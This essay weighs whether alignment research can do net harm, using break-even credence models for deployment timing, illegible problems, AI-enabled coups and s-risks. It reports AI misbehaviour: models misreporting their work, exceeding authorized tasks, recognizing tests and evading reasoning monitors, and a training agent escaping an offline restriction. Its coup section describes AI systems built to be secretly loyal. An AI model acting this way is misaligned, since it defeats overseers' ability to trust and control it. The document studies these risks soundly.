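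One commenter in the discussion cared most about the interval between when people understand the basic shape of what will become AGI and when strong superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, arrives. They valued each doubling of that interval at roughly 0.5 to 1 percent of the future. They also thought some capabilities research could be good, because keeping real systems close to the limit of what is technically possible might lengthen the interval.

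We can compare this claim with the toy model if 1 percent of the future counts as 1 point of success. Suppose some capabilities research stretches the interval from two years to four, a gain of 0.5 to 1 point, but brings superintelligence two years closer. If superintelligence is between 20 and 40 years away and alignment needs a long sequence of research, losing those two years lowers success by 3 points. The research is then net harmful if the credence that alignment needs a long sequence is above a threshold of 17 to 33 percent, depending on the size of the gain. But another commenter asked why the research wouldn't bring both ends of the interval forward equally, in which case there would be no gain to offset the loss.

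A third commenter expected the interval to be negative, because they thought people would build superintelligence before understanding what it was made of. This could happen if a program that evolves solutions by trial and error produced it. Doubling an interval of minus two years gives minus four, which is worse. The two valuations can't be averaged, because they come from different beliefs about whether understanding comes first.

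Extra years may be valuable even if alignment research doesn't need many years in sequence. *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage?* argues that on longer timelines, AI will probably take longer to go from roughly human ability to far beyond it, which gives institutions a better chance to respond. Someone who accepts this should subtract something from the 5-point benefit too.

### If AI systems do the research

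Long sequences of research are hardest to justify if AI systems can soon do the research themselves. A system that thinks ten times faster than a person could, in principle, finish 25 years of sequential work in two and a half years.

Suppose dangerous AI is T years away, and in the last y of those years AI systems do sequential research k times as fast as people do now. The total amount of sequential work, measured in human years, is

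(T − y) + ky

With T = 10, y = 2 and k = 10, the total is 8 + 20, or 28 years, so even a 25-year sequence fits into a decade. Losing one of the early years leaves 27, which is still enough. Losing half a year from the final period leaves 8 + 15, or 23, which is too few. Under these assumptions, a project that used up a year in the past did little harm, but one that shortens the period of automated research by a few months could leave too little time to finish the sequence.

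The evidence that AI can do alignment research is strongest for work that was already easy to do in parallel. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested whether agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 could reduce ten known failures, such as deception and giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs. For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, proposing training methods and testing them on small models. Human researchers had up to eight hours to propose a method, and submitted ideas for seven of the failures. The agents beat the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favors the agents, because the humans couldn't test and revise their ideas, and the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts.

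Starting the agents from human ideas made no difference to their scores. But *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), which studied agents creating benchmarks instead of improving scores on existing ones, found that humans still played a pivotal role, particularly in forming the ideas. These results suggest that agents are better at improving a measure than at deciding what to measure. Africa (2026) similarly says in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* that AI is rapidly automating the technical work, while turning vague concerns into precise questions still depends on human judgment. In March 2026, he thought this was unlikely to change within 18 months.

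Automating only the parallel work weakens the case for a project that gives up time to get more of that work done. If agents will soon do most of the 900 years of work cheaply, the project's benefit shrinks, because the work would have been done anyway. Suppose the benefit falls from 5 points to 1 while the loss stays at 3. The project then does more harm than good in expectation if the credence that alignment needs a long sequence is above 25 percent, down from 63 percent.

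Much therefore depends on whether AI speeds up the slow, theoretical part before it speeds up capabilities. *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* forecasts that most areas of capabilities research will become ten times faster before safety research does. Its author rated ten research areas from 1 to 10 on seven factors, such as how clear the feedback is, and combined the ratings with those of three chatbots. Alignment theory came last at 4.04, against averages of 5.21 for the five safety areas and 6.45 for the five capabilities areas. Nearly three quarters of its score comes from one factor, its low need for computing power, and it got 1.38 for quality of feedback.

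The author spent about a week on the forecast and warned that the results are sensitive to the weights. A commenter disputed the ratings for task length, arguing that capabilities research will slow down when testing a new system means waiting weeks or months for it to finish a task, while much alignment research can still use short tasks. Under the author's weights, changing these ratings can't reverse the order of the averages. Even if every capabilities area got the lowest possible rating for task length and every safety area got the highest, the averages would be about 5.9 for capabilities and 5.7 for safety. The objection could reverse the order only if task length deserves more weight, which it may.

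Speed may also be less useful in alignment than in other sciences. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) points out that nineteenth-century physicists widely believed in an aether that carried light waves, until an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory in 1905 led them to abandon it. Physics recovers from such mistakes because new experiments expose them. In alignment, the test that exposes an overconfident safety assessment may be the release of a misaligned system, so researchers can't rely on trial and error. Agents with the same training are also likely to make the same mistakes, so running a thousand of them is a poor substitute for a new generation of researchers with fresh ideas.

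Chen and colleagues' agents could try hundreds of methods because each took about half an hour of training. Harder failures may appear only after an AI system has worked for days, and the researchers expect that alignment might then improve more slowly than capabilities. The position paper *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* disputes the idea that most alignment work could happen in a critical period of 6 to 12 months, arguing that the main constraint is institutional capacity rather than intelligence.

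All of this makes it risky to assume that AI will shorten whatever sequence of research alignment needs, though it doesn't show that alignment needs 25 years of human thought. AI could also shorten the sequence too late. Carlsmith, whose six-step model Froolow used, argues in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* that by the time AI can automate science broadly, much of the time that alignment needed may be gone.

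Building automated alignment researchers could itself use up that time. In *Richard Ngo's Shortform*, Ngo worries that an organization called Resolution will produce a lot of capabilities progress by trying to automate alignment research, because building an automated alignment researcher is so similar to building an automated capabilities researcher. Suppose eight years of ordinary research are followed by two years in which AI does sequential work five times as fast as people, for a total of 18 years of work at human speed. If better tools double the AI's speed but also halve the final period to one year, the total is still 18.

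## Research that makes developers more willing to deploy

Alignment research can bring danger closer without making any AI system more powerful, because developers are more willing to deploy a system that seems safe. Take a robot that cleans houses well but occasionally injures a baby. No company could sell it. Research that stops the injuries turns the robot into a product, and the profits pay for more powerful robots. (The commercial effects of RLHF may be an example.)

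The developer of a system that could kill everyone also has a personal reason to hold it back. The developer will deploy only if the risk it perceives is below the level it accepts, and that level is a break-even credence. Suppose a catastrophe would be 4 times as bad for the developer as success would be good. The developer then gains on average by deploying when the probability of catastrophe is below 1/(1 + 4), or 20 percent. If we count everyone's interests, including those of future generations, a catastrophe might be 99 times as bad as success would be good, and the threshold would be 1 percent. A developer with accurate beliefs would therefore accept a 15 percent risk, which is far too high for everyone else.

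Developers' beliefs may also be wrong. If no major AI disaster has happened by then, they may underestimate the danger. People are often cautious about risk but bad at judging small chances of enormous losses, so it isn't clear which way they would err. Research does harm if it lowers the perceived risk below 20 percent while the true risk is still much higher, and waiting would have led to a safer system.

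### Whether the developer would deploy anyway

Suppose a new system has a 40 percent chance of causing a catastrophe if its developer deploys it now, and a research project cuts that to 30 percent. If the developer would have deployed the system anyway, the project lowers the risk by 10 points. But if the project persuades the developer to deploy instead of waiting, and waiting would have cut the risk to 20 percent, the project raises the risk by 10 points. The break-even credence that the developer would have deployed anyway is 10/(10 + 10), or 50 percent. If waiting would have cut the risk only to 25 percent, the project raises the risk by 5 points, and the break-even credence is 5/(10 + 5), or one third.

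How much waiting helps depends on which risks the developer can see. Suppose that 25 of the 40 percentage points of risk come from problems the developer knows about and 15 from problems it doesn't. (Adding the two is a simplification.) The developer accepts a visible risk of up to 20 percent, so it holds the system back. The project then cuts the visible risk to 15 percent, and the developer deploys with a true risk of 30 percent. Without the project, the developer would wait until other work slowly brought the visible risk down to 20 percent, and the true risk at deployment would be 20 percent plus whatever remained of the hidden risk.

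| Hidden risk left after waiting | True risk after waiting | Break-even credence that the developer would deploy anyway |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 20% | 50% |
| 5 points | 25% | 33% |
| 10 points | 30% | 0% |
| 15 points | 35% | None, because the project helps either way |

The project can do harm only if waiting removes more than 5 of the 15 points of hidden risk. If nobody uses the extra time to find and fix hidden problems, the delay reduces risk less than the project does.

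Competitors can also make waiting less valuable. Suppose waiting carries a 20 percent risk unless a rival deploys a system with a 45 percent risk in the meantime. If the rival has more than a 40 percent chance of doing so, the average risk from waiting is above 30 percent, so the project helps even when it triggers deployment.

A very cautious developer might hold the system back with or without the project. Suppose someone thinks the highest risk the developer will accept is equally likely to be anywhere between 5 and 45 percent. The developer then has a 50 percent chance of deploying anyway, a 25 percent chance of deploying because of the project, and a 25 percent chance of still waiting. If waiting removes all the hidden risk, triggering deployment loses 10 points on average. The project's expected value is a 5-point gain from the cases where the developer deploys anyway, minus a 2.5-point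 loss from the cases where the project triggers deployment. This leaves a net gain of 2.5 points, plus any benefit from the research if the developer still waits.

Work that changes only the developer's beliefs is much worse. A poor test might lower the visible risk from 25 to 15 percent while the true risk stays at 40 percent. The test has no benefit if the developer would have deployed anyway, and it can add 20 percentage points of risk if the developer would have waited. A test that reveals hidden risk also leaves the system just as dangerous, but it gives the developer a reason to wait.

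### Safety by degrees or all at once

The value of the research also depends on whether safety improves gradually or all at once. If it improves gradually, every advance makes a catastrophe less likely or less severe. If not, a system remains dangerous until researchers have done enough work, so a partial solution is almost worthless.

Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that the developer deploys now, and otherwise it waits until researchers have done 60 units of work. Each extra unit raises the chance of immediate deployment by 1 percentage point. If safety improves gradually, each unit also lowers the risk by 1 percentage point, from 80 percent after 20 units to 40 percent after 60. If safety arrives all at once, the best estimate of the number of units needed is 50, with a standard deviation of 10. The table shows how one more unit changes the overall chance of catastrophe.

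| Work done so far | Safety by degrees | Safety all at once |
|---|---|---|
| 20 units | −0.1 points | +0.8 points |
| 50 units | −0.4 points | −1.7 points |

Suppose a system becomes safe only when alignment research reaches some threshold. If researchers have done only 20 units, a system deployed immediately will almost certainly fail, and one more unit lowers its risk by only 0.05 percentage points. But if the developer deploys now because of that unit instead of waiting, the risk rises from 16 percent to nearly 100 percent. After 50 units, the next unit has a reasonable chance of being the one that makes the system safe, so the benefit is much larger than the harm. The harder alignment is, the more likely current research is still at the early stage where it does harm.

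Even if safety comes by degrees, research is sure to help only if it doesn't change when developers deploy. For example, if each unit of research raised the chance of immediate deployment by 2 points instead of 1, the twenty-first unit would increase the overall risk by about 0.3 points.

The most dangerous possibility is that systems look safe until they suddenly become unsafe. For example, a system might become able to recognize when people are testing it, and behave well only then. Developers who had fixed every failure in their weaker products would expect the next one to be safe too. Without those fixes, the weaker products might have been too unreliable to sell, leaving the developers with less money and less confidence.

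Companies already have good reasons to fix failures in their own products. An outside researcher who helps them may add little to total safety work and mainly free up company money for building more powerful systems. Companies have less reason to pay for theoretical research on future systems, because their competitors could use the results too. That research is less likely to happen without outside funding, which makes its potential benefit and harm both larger. The harm would be worst if a theory made an almost general AI system reliable enough to sell when it was still too unsafe for humanity to survive.

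### Problems that decision-makers can't see

In *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, Wei Dai (2025) calls a safety problem legible if company leaders and policymakers understand it, and illegible if it is obscure or falls in a common blind spot. Leaders and policymakers are unlikely to allow deployment while a legible problem seems unsolved, but they may allow it without a solution to an illegible one. Wei Dai concludes that work on highly legible problems has low or even negative value, because it brings deployment forward and leaves less time for the illegible problems, and argues that researchers should focus on the illegible ones instead.

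*Problems I've Tried to Legibilize* (2025) gives his examples of illegible problems. One is that people tend to neglect risks while trying to do good. Another is that AI systems may need to be good at philosophy to avoid catastrophic mistakes after they surpass humans. He doubts that anyone can make all his examples legible to the people who matter, even with great effort.

Wei Dai thinks that making an illegible problem highly legible is almost as good as solving it. The example with 25 points of visible risk and 15 of hidden risk shows why. If researchers solve the hidden problems, the developer waits until the visible risk falls to 20 percent, which is then also the true risk. If researchers only make the hidden problems visible, the developer sees a risk of 40 percent and waits longer for it to fall to the same 20 percent. But if the developer would deploy immediately in either case,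 solving the hidden problems cuts the risk from 40 to 25 percent, while making them visible leaves it at 40.

One commenter on the 2025 post doubted that leaders would stop for a visible problem. About a week after xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler," the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI. Another expected competitive pressure to lead companies to deploy even a system with a clearly demonstrated 20 percent chance of catastrophic safety problems. If they are right, the credence that developers will deploy anyway should be high, and work on legible problems is valuable. The first commenter also warned that problems may be legible because they are important, in which case Wei Dai's advice would move scarce researchers to less useful work.

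Another commenter was suspicious of any argument that something shouldn't be improved because other people will respond badly. Wei Dai replied that the usual argument against making AI more powerful has the same form, since a powerful system does harm only if someone deploys it too early or fails to secure it. This reply is fair, but it shows only that an argument of this form can be sound. The size of the effect still depends on how developers behave.

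Researchers may also need to solve legible problems before less legible ones. Wei Dai reads Christiano's defense of RLHF this way. He replies that there may be problems even less legible than the ones Christiano hoped to reach, and that these would be safer and more valuable to work on. Another objection is that problems become legible gradually, and people often come to understand a problem because others worked on it when it was only half understood.

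If Wei Dai is right, the same research on a problem can change from good to harmful when leaders start to take the problem seriously. He recommends changing direction at that point. This may be hard for people who earn a living from the research, especially if only they can judge its value. A commenter on *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize* thought that alignment work inside AI companies is almost by definition on legible problems, but would make exceptions for people who can explain why their work is not.

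### When only careful developers adopt the safeguards

An argument posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2026 has research doing harm by slowing down the wrong companies. It has four premises:

1. Companies with more capable AI improve it faster.
2. Cautious companies develop AI more slowly than reckless ones.
3. Reckless companies are more likely to cause human extinction.
4. Without strong advocacy and policy work, cautious companies will adopt more of the safeguards that outside researchers recommend.

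Each new safeguard then slows cautious companies while reckless companies carry on. Investment and self-improving AI systems widen the gap until a reckless company leads.

The post describes the second premise as perhaps the weakest, but defends it. Safety checks use computing power, and failed checks lead to slow repairs. Cautious companies may also turn down profitable contracts. It mentions that the US government designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, which stopped federal contractors from using its products.

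The second premise is plausible for a long series of tests before each release, but less so for a technique that makes a product both safer and easier to sell. Such a technique would help the cautious company keep up. Its danger, as described earlier, is that it makes developers too willing to deploy. The same piece of research is therefore unlikely to do much harm both by making cautious companies fall behind and by making developers too willing to deploy.

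The size of the slowdown also matters. Suppose a cautious company's system has a 20 percent chance of causing a catastrophe and a reckless company's has a 50 percent chance. The cautious company has a 60 percent chance of leading, so the overall risk is 0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 50, or 32 percent. A new safeguard cuts the cautious company's risk to 15 percent. If it also slows the company enough to cut its chance of leading to 50 percent, the overall risk rises slightly to 32.5 percent. The safeguard lowers the overall risk as long as it reduces the cautious company's chance of leading by less than about 8.6 percentage points.

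The author recommends spending more on policy, preferably without cutting research budgets. If a law requires every company to adopt a safeguard, a cautious company doesn't fall behind its competitors by adopting it. But lawmakers would first need to know which safeguards work, so the argument supports adding regulation more than it supports doing less research.

### What happened with GPT-6.1 Astra

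OpenAI's releases in late 2026 show how alignment results can both encourage and prevent deployment. On September 3, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* called the new model the company's most aligned and told users they could delegate tasks to it with greater confidence. It cited a new test of whether a model exceeds its permissions when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model, did so 48 percent of the time without its usual safeguards, while GPT-6 Astra never did.

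Other evidence was less reassuring. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found GPT-6 Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorized attacks in simulations, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. Transformer, an AI news site, reported concerns that the model might be behaving well because it knew people were testing it. On September 9, OpenAI added a warning to its safety report, *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings.

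On September 28, OpenAI said it had shelved the release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that internal tests had found more deceptive behavior than in the previous model. GPT-6.1 Astra sometimes misreported what it had done and tended to go beyond its authorized tasks without asking. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar." Mint adds that it was less likely to give up on difficult tasks, so OpenAI faced a trade-off between persistence and keeping the model within its permissions.

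This was a bad time for OpenAI to hold back a model. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* reports that Anthropic released a new model the same day, and that OpenAI intended to keep the model underlying GPT-6.1 Astra and train it further for later versions. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17, days before Anthropic's stock market debut, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

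GPT-6.2 Astra did not clearly improve on GPT-6 Astra in OpenAI's safety report, which Mowshowitz (2026) reviews in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. The two models had similar results on most alignment tests, but GPT-6.2 Astra was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work and showed more signs of recognizing tests. In some tests, it was also better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. Mowshowitz thinks similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because he expects tests to become more misleading as models improve. These comparisons are with GPT-6 Astra, so they don't show how much safer GPT-6.2 Astra is than the version OpenAI shelved.

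The case is good evidence that alignment results can stop a release even under commercial pressure. This strengthens the argument that alignment research can do harm, because a developer that waits after bad results may deploy after good ones. Suppose someone starts with a 50 percent credence that OpenAI would deploy a dangerous system whatever the tests showed. They think a decision like this one had a 10 percent chance if OpenAI would deploy anyway, and a 50 percent chance if the tests matter. After the decision, their credence that OpenAI would deploy anyway falls to 17 percent. At that credence, the project in the original example, which breaks even at 50 percent, has an expected loss of 6.7 points.

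But that update is too large for decisions about much more dangerous systems. The earlier model stayed on sale, and the next version arrived less than seven weeks after the start of October. Customers also dislike a model that ignores its instructions or lies about its work, so OpenAI had a commercial reason to wait. The decision is weak evidence about whether a company would wait for years, with a competitor ahead, because of a danger that users never notice.

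OpenAI's separate pause in training is closer to Wei Dai's concern. In September an agent in training got around a restriction meant to keep it offline and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI paused training of its most capable systems and, as Bloomberg reports, resumed only after cutting off their internet access. Cutting off access addresses the visible problem, the escape route, but it doesn't show that the next model will be disposed to stay within its limits.

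### The case for technical work even if alignment is hard

In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, supports serious efforts to slow AI down when safety requires it. But he disagrees with advocates who want the AI safety community to effectively give up on technical progress and work almost entirely on restraint. He thinks it is well worth learning how to make AI systems safe, especially systems that can do alignment research themselves, even for someone who expects this to be difficult.

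His main reason is that restraint gives researchers time to work on alignment. He doubts that countries could keep up strict limits for decades, because many groups might develop AI unsafely, political leaders change, and limits on algorithms research are hard to verify. In the earlier example, waiting lowers the risk from 40 to 20 percent only because someone does useful alignment research in the meantime. The danger of early deployment is therefore a reason to choose research carefully, but not to stop all of it, unless people can hold back dangerous AI indefinitely.

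Waiting also carries risks. Carlsmith uses a 0.1 percent yearly risk of existential catastrophe from causes other than AI, and a 0.75 percent yearly risk of death for the average person. Suppose the wait in the example takes ten years, and safe AI would remove both risks. For humanity's survival, the wait adds about 1 point of other risk, so early deployment raises total risk by 9 points instead of 10, and the break-even credence falls from 50 to 47 percent. For someone who cares only about their own survival, the wait adds about 7.5 points, so early deployment raises total risk by only 2.5 points, and the break-even credence falls to 20 percent. Carlsmith gives great weight to future generations, so the first calculation is closer to his view.

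He also describes a race between two countries in which safety research could make restraint harder. The risk of extinction is 50 percent if one country rushes to build superintelligence while the other waits, and 10 percent if both wait. The extra 40 points may be enough to make each country wait if it expects the other to wait. Suppose research cuts the risk from rushing to 20 percent without changing the risk when both wait. If a country would have rushed anyway, the research lowers the risk by 30 points. But a country that badly wants to win may now accept the extra 10 points, and if the research leads it to rush, the risk rises from 10 to 20 percent. The break-even credence that the country would have rushed anyway is 10/(30 + 10), or 25 percent.

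An enforceable agreement to wait would remove that temptation. Carlsmith thinks a single country could reasonably make it illegal to proceed unless a neutral third party certifies that an AI system meets clear safety standards. A developer could then no longer deploy a system just because it found the risk acceptable. A misleading test could still fool the certifier, but research that made a system somewhat safer could not lead to deployment until the system met those standards.

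## Alignment when the feared outcome is worse than AI takeover

The objections so far are that alignment research uses up time or encourages early deployment. A different worry is that the research will work, and that its success could lead to something worse than the AI takeover it prevents. For example, an AI system could pass every safety test, do exactly what its owner asks, and help that owner overthrow a government.

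Two outcomes are the main candidates for being worse than AI takeover. In the first, a few people use obedient AI to seize power and keep it. In the second, developers align a powerful system almost correctly, and the remaining error leads it to create suffering on a vast scale. *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2017) defines s-risks as risks of severe suffering on an astronomical scale, and argues that they are about as severe and as probable as the risk of extinction. The two outcomes can overlap, because future rulers might cause suffering deliberately, as Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* points out.

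### One formula for both outcomes

Give an AI takeover the value 0 and a good future the value 1, and let t be the value of the feared outcome on the same scale. Suppose a project moves m percentage points of probability away from AI takeover and towards futures shaped by human goals, either because people stay in charge or because an AI system pursues goals that people tried to give it. A share s of those points goes to the feared outcome and the rest to a good future. The project's expected value is

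value = m × [(1 − s) + st] = m × [1 − s(1 − t)]

which is zero at

break-even share = 1 / (1 − t)

The project does good if s is below this share and harm if s is above it. The size of the project, m, affects how much good or harm it does but not which one. This is the earlier formula H/(B + H) in another form, with B = 1, H = −t, and s as the credence that the project does harm.

| Value of the feared outcome (t) | Break-even share |
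|---|---|
| 0 or above | The sign never reverses |
| −1 | 50% |
| −4 | 20% |
| −9 | 10% |
| −99 | 1% |

At t = −1, the feared outcome is as far below an AI takeover as a good future is above it. At t = 0, it is exactly as bad as an AI takeover, so a project that only moves probability out of AI takeover can't make things worse.

The break-even point now depends on a moral judgment as well as a credence. Suppose two people agree that a project moves 10 points and that 20 percent of those points go to the feared outcome. One thinks t is −1 and expects a gain of 6 points. The other thinks t is −9 and expects a loss of 10. They could agree on every fact about AI and still disagree about the project, because one of them thinks a future full of suffering is much worse than the other does.

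Facts do affect t, though, and the most important may be how long the feared outcome lasts. Suppose a cruel dictatorship has a value of −9 if it lasts forever. If it lasts for only the first 1 percent of the future and a good future follows, the whole future has a value of 0.99 − 0.09, or 0.9. Preventing an AI takeover is then worthwhile even if a dictatorship is certain to come first.

Someone who is unsure about t can use its average, because the project's value changes linearly with t. If −1 and −9 seem equally plausible, the average t is −5 and the break-even share is 17 percent, whereas averaging the two break-even shares, 50 and 10 percent, would wrongly give 30. A small credence in an extreme view can largely determine the average. Someone who gives 99 percent credence to a t of 0 and 1 percent to −999 gets an average of about −10 and a break-even share of 9 percent. This averaging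 assumes that the gap between an AI takeover and a good future is equally important on both moral views, which is hard to defend.

### How obedient AI could concentrate power

Dictators today need soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom may refuse to cooperate. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from a research organization, describes three ways that AI far beyond today's could remove this limit:

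- **Open loyalty.** A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that put his orders first. In one of the report's scenarios, a military under pressure to deploy quickly buys robots trained to follow both the law and the head of state, with no clear rule for when the two conflict.
- **Secret loyalty.** The head of an AI company could order the company's AI workforce to make the next generation of systems secretly loyal to him. Those systems could pass the loyalty on to their successors until some of them ran military equipment.
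- **Exclusive access.** A few people could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to design weapons, hack into military robots or plan a takeover.

The ruler could then use AI to preserve and pursue his goals far into the future, perhaps indefinitely.

Forethought thinks coups are a danger whether or not alignment succeeds. If it succeeds, AI systems can be loyal to one person. If it fails and nobody notices, a plotter may use the systems anyway, and the systems may later seize power for themselves. Only obvious misalignment would make a coup less likely, because a plotter would be afraid to rely on the systems. Alignment research therefore adds to the risk of a coup mainly when it makes systems that a plotter would otherwise distrust seem dependable.

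A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* noted that a person attempting such a coup has to trust AI with enormous power and can't easily use other people to control it. The attempt would therefore make it much easier for a misaligned system to take over. If so, preventing coups also prevents some AI takeovers.

The share s has to include everything the project adds to the risk of the feared outcome. Suppose a project cuts the chance of an AI takeover from 20 to 10 percent and so raises the chance of human control from 80 to 90 percent. If a tenth of the futures under human control are dictatorships with or without the project, the chance of dictatorship rises from 8 to 9 percent. Dictatorship then accounts for 1 of the 10 percentage points removed from takeover, so s is 10 percent and the project does good unless t is below −9.

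But the project may also make coups easier in futures where no AI takeover would have happened. If the proportion of futures without AI takeover that end in dictatorship rises from 10 to 15 percent, the overall chance of dictatorship rises from 8 to 13.5 percent. Then s is 55 percent and the sign of the project's value reverses at t = −0.82. If the proportion rises to 25 percent, the chance of dictatorship rises by 14.5 percentage points while the chance of AI takeover falls by only 10, so the project does harm even if dictatorship and AI takeover are equally bad. A small effect on futures already safe from AI takeover can therefore outweigh a large reduction in takeover risk.

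### Nielsen's objection to alignment as a goal

The physicist Michael Nielsen also worries about the power that AI gives to people. In *ASI existential risk* (2025), he argues that the basic danger is how much destructive power superintelligence confers, whether people or machines use it. His main fear is that superintelligence will reveal cheap ways to kill most of humanity, such as an engineered virus that a doomsday cult could make. Safeguards in one company's model offer little protection if others build models without them. He cites work by the biologist Kevin Esvelt and colleagues, who spent a few hundred dollars retraining an open model to make it far more helpful for producing pandemic agents.

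Human extinction caused by a cult's virus is roughly as bad as extinction caused by a rogue AI, so t is about zero. If alignment only moved probability from rogue AI to the virus, it would be useless but not harmful. Nielsen thinks much alignment work is harmful because it also makes AI products more attractive and brings superintelligence closer, before institutions can cope with it. For example, if a project reduces the risk of AI takeover by 2 percentage points but increases the risk of catastrophe from new weapons by 3, overall risk rises by 1 point. His argument needs an estimate of the added risk, which he doesn't give.

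Nielsen wants people to work on governance and defenses outside the AI companies, and he thinks most alignment research makes those companies more powerful. AI safety researcher Steve Byrnes objected that if a single superintelligence will end up in control, alignment must be the goal. Nielsen replied that alignment is only part of making superintelligence safe, and that companies will pay for it anyway. He also thought that alignment work had probably made control by a single system less likely, even while speeding up progress towards it. If he is right, alignment work could either increase or reduce the concentration of power.

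### Karnofsky on offsetting dangers

Holden Karnofsky, a cofounder of Open Philanthropy who now works at Anthropic, worries about AI systems taking over and about the wrong people taking over. In *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, an 80,000 Hours podcast interview that Rob Wiblin recorded in July 2025, he says that the two dangers "tend to offset each other" and that reducing one can worsen the other. *Quotes*, a forum post that collects warnings about AI safety work backfiring, reprints the remark but omits the next sentence, in which Karnofsky says that some work reduces both.

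Karnofsky was explaining why he doubts anyone can be confident that their AI work does good, and he puts the odds for his own work only slightly above even. He didn't say how closely the two dangers offset each other. Earlier in the interview, he guessed that a human takeover is less likely than an AI takeover, though perhaps not by much. He thought a human takeover would be about as bad, and probably worse if he had to guess, because people may be vindictive or want others to suffer.

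These guesses are fairly favorable to alignment research. If a human takeover is as bad as an AI takeover, a project does good as long as it lowers the chance of AI takeover by more than it raises the chance of human takeover. If a human takeover is somewhat worse, with t at −0.25, the break-even share is 80 percent. A project that lowers the chance of AI takeover by 10 percentage points would then do harm only if it raised the chance of human takeover by more than 8 points. The added risk of human takeover would cancel the benefit only if human takeovers were much worse than AI takeovers or the research made them much more likely.

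The tension is stronger for policies about who controls AI. Wiblin said that safety rules are easier to enforce with fewer AI projects, but that spreading AI widely makes it harder for one group to dominate. In a later interview, also in *Quotes*, he said that the right policy depends on the relative size of the two risks. He added that similarly informed people put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control anywhere from 0.1 to 50 percent.

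Suppose a policy of limiting advanced AI to one project halves the chance of an AI takeover but adds 2 percentage points to the chance of a human takeover. Someone who puts the chance of an AI takeover at 50 percent thinks the policy lowers it by 25 points, while someone who puts it at 0.1 percent thinks the policy lowers it by 0.05 points. If the two outcomes are equally bad, the policy does more good than harm when the chance of an AI takeover is above 4 percent. That threshold rises to 8 percent if t is −1 and to 40 percent if t is −9. The credence in AI takeover affects whether the policy does more good than harm because the added 2 points of human takeover risk stay the same when that credence is lower.

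### Would a human ruler be worse than an AI?

In a rough research note, *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, Davidson (2025) thinks it plausible that a human ruler would be worse than an AI one. People fall far short of their own moral standards, and current AI models are nicer, more patient and more honest than people. Developers can also choose training data that encourages good behavior, while people often benefit from behaving badly. However, future systems will spend more of their training on economically useful tasks, which could make them less nice.

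A takeover is also evidence about whoever carries it out. An AI system that seizes power probably has goals its developers failed to correct, and a person who does so is probably unusually ruthless. A comment on *Human takeover might be worse than AI takeover* argued that this evidence matters more for AI, because people's values vary within a fairly narrow range, while nobody knows much about what future AI systems will value. Even if AI systems have better values on average, the values that lead to a takeover could be much worse. Another commenter recalled that several people had considered the question and concluded that a human takeover would probably be better.

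This dispute affects alignment research less than it may seem to. Suppose an empty universe is worth 0, a good future 100, an AI takeover 30 and a human takeover 20. The human takeover is then 10 points worse than the AI takeover, and the good future is 70 points better. On the scale used for the formula, t is −10/70, or −0.14, and the break-even share is 87.5 percent. If the human ruler instead fills the world with misery, an outcome worth −100, t is −1.86 and the break-even share is 35 percent. To show that alignment is dangerous, one would therefore have to show that a human takeover would be worse than an AI takeover by an amount comparable to what humanity stands to gain from a good future.

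### Alignment that almost succeeds

Brian Tomasik, who writes at Reducing Suffering, calls the second feared outcome a near miss. An AI system whose only goal is to make paperclips places no intrinsic value on the existence of minds. A system that developers have aimed at human values does, so a mistake in its goals could lead it to create a huge number of suffering minds.

His simplest example is an AI system that contains a perfect description of what people value, but with a plus sign changed to a minus. The system would try to create the worst future it could, and a more accurate description would make that future worse. Redundant checks should catch an error this simple. In his slightly more realistic example, people ask for as many happy minds as possible, but the system's definition of happiness is slightly wrong, so it fills the universe with minds that have severe depression or anxiety.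 Most of these minds would suffer far less than the victims of a system trying to cause suffering.

Tomasik gives a real case in which an almost correct message did harm that a string of random letters would not have done. In 2016, an aide on Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign replied to a question about a fake security warning. By his own account, he meant to call it "illegitimate" but typed "legitimate," and told a colleague that the password should be changed. Hackers got into the account.

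Tomasik also calculates a break-even probability. Suppose the future will by default contain one millionth of the suffering that an AI system could create. Giving the system a goal of preventing suffering could at best remove that millionth, but if the goal's sign were reversed, the system would create the maximum. The goal does more harm than good in expectation if the chance of a reversal is above one in a million. The formula gives the same break-even share, 1/1,000,000, when the default is worth 0, removing all its suffering is worth 1, and the maximum is worth −999,999.

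This calculation covers adding one goal to an AI system and counts only suffering. Counting only happiness gives the opposite result if the future contains very little happiness by default, because reversing the goal's sign can remove only that small amount, while success can add an enormous amount. Someone who cares about both could value the worst possible future at −1, −9 or lower, depending on how they weigh extreme suffering against extreme happiness.

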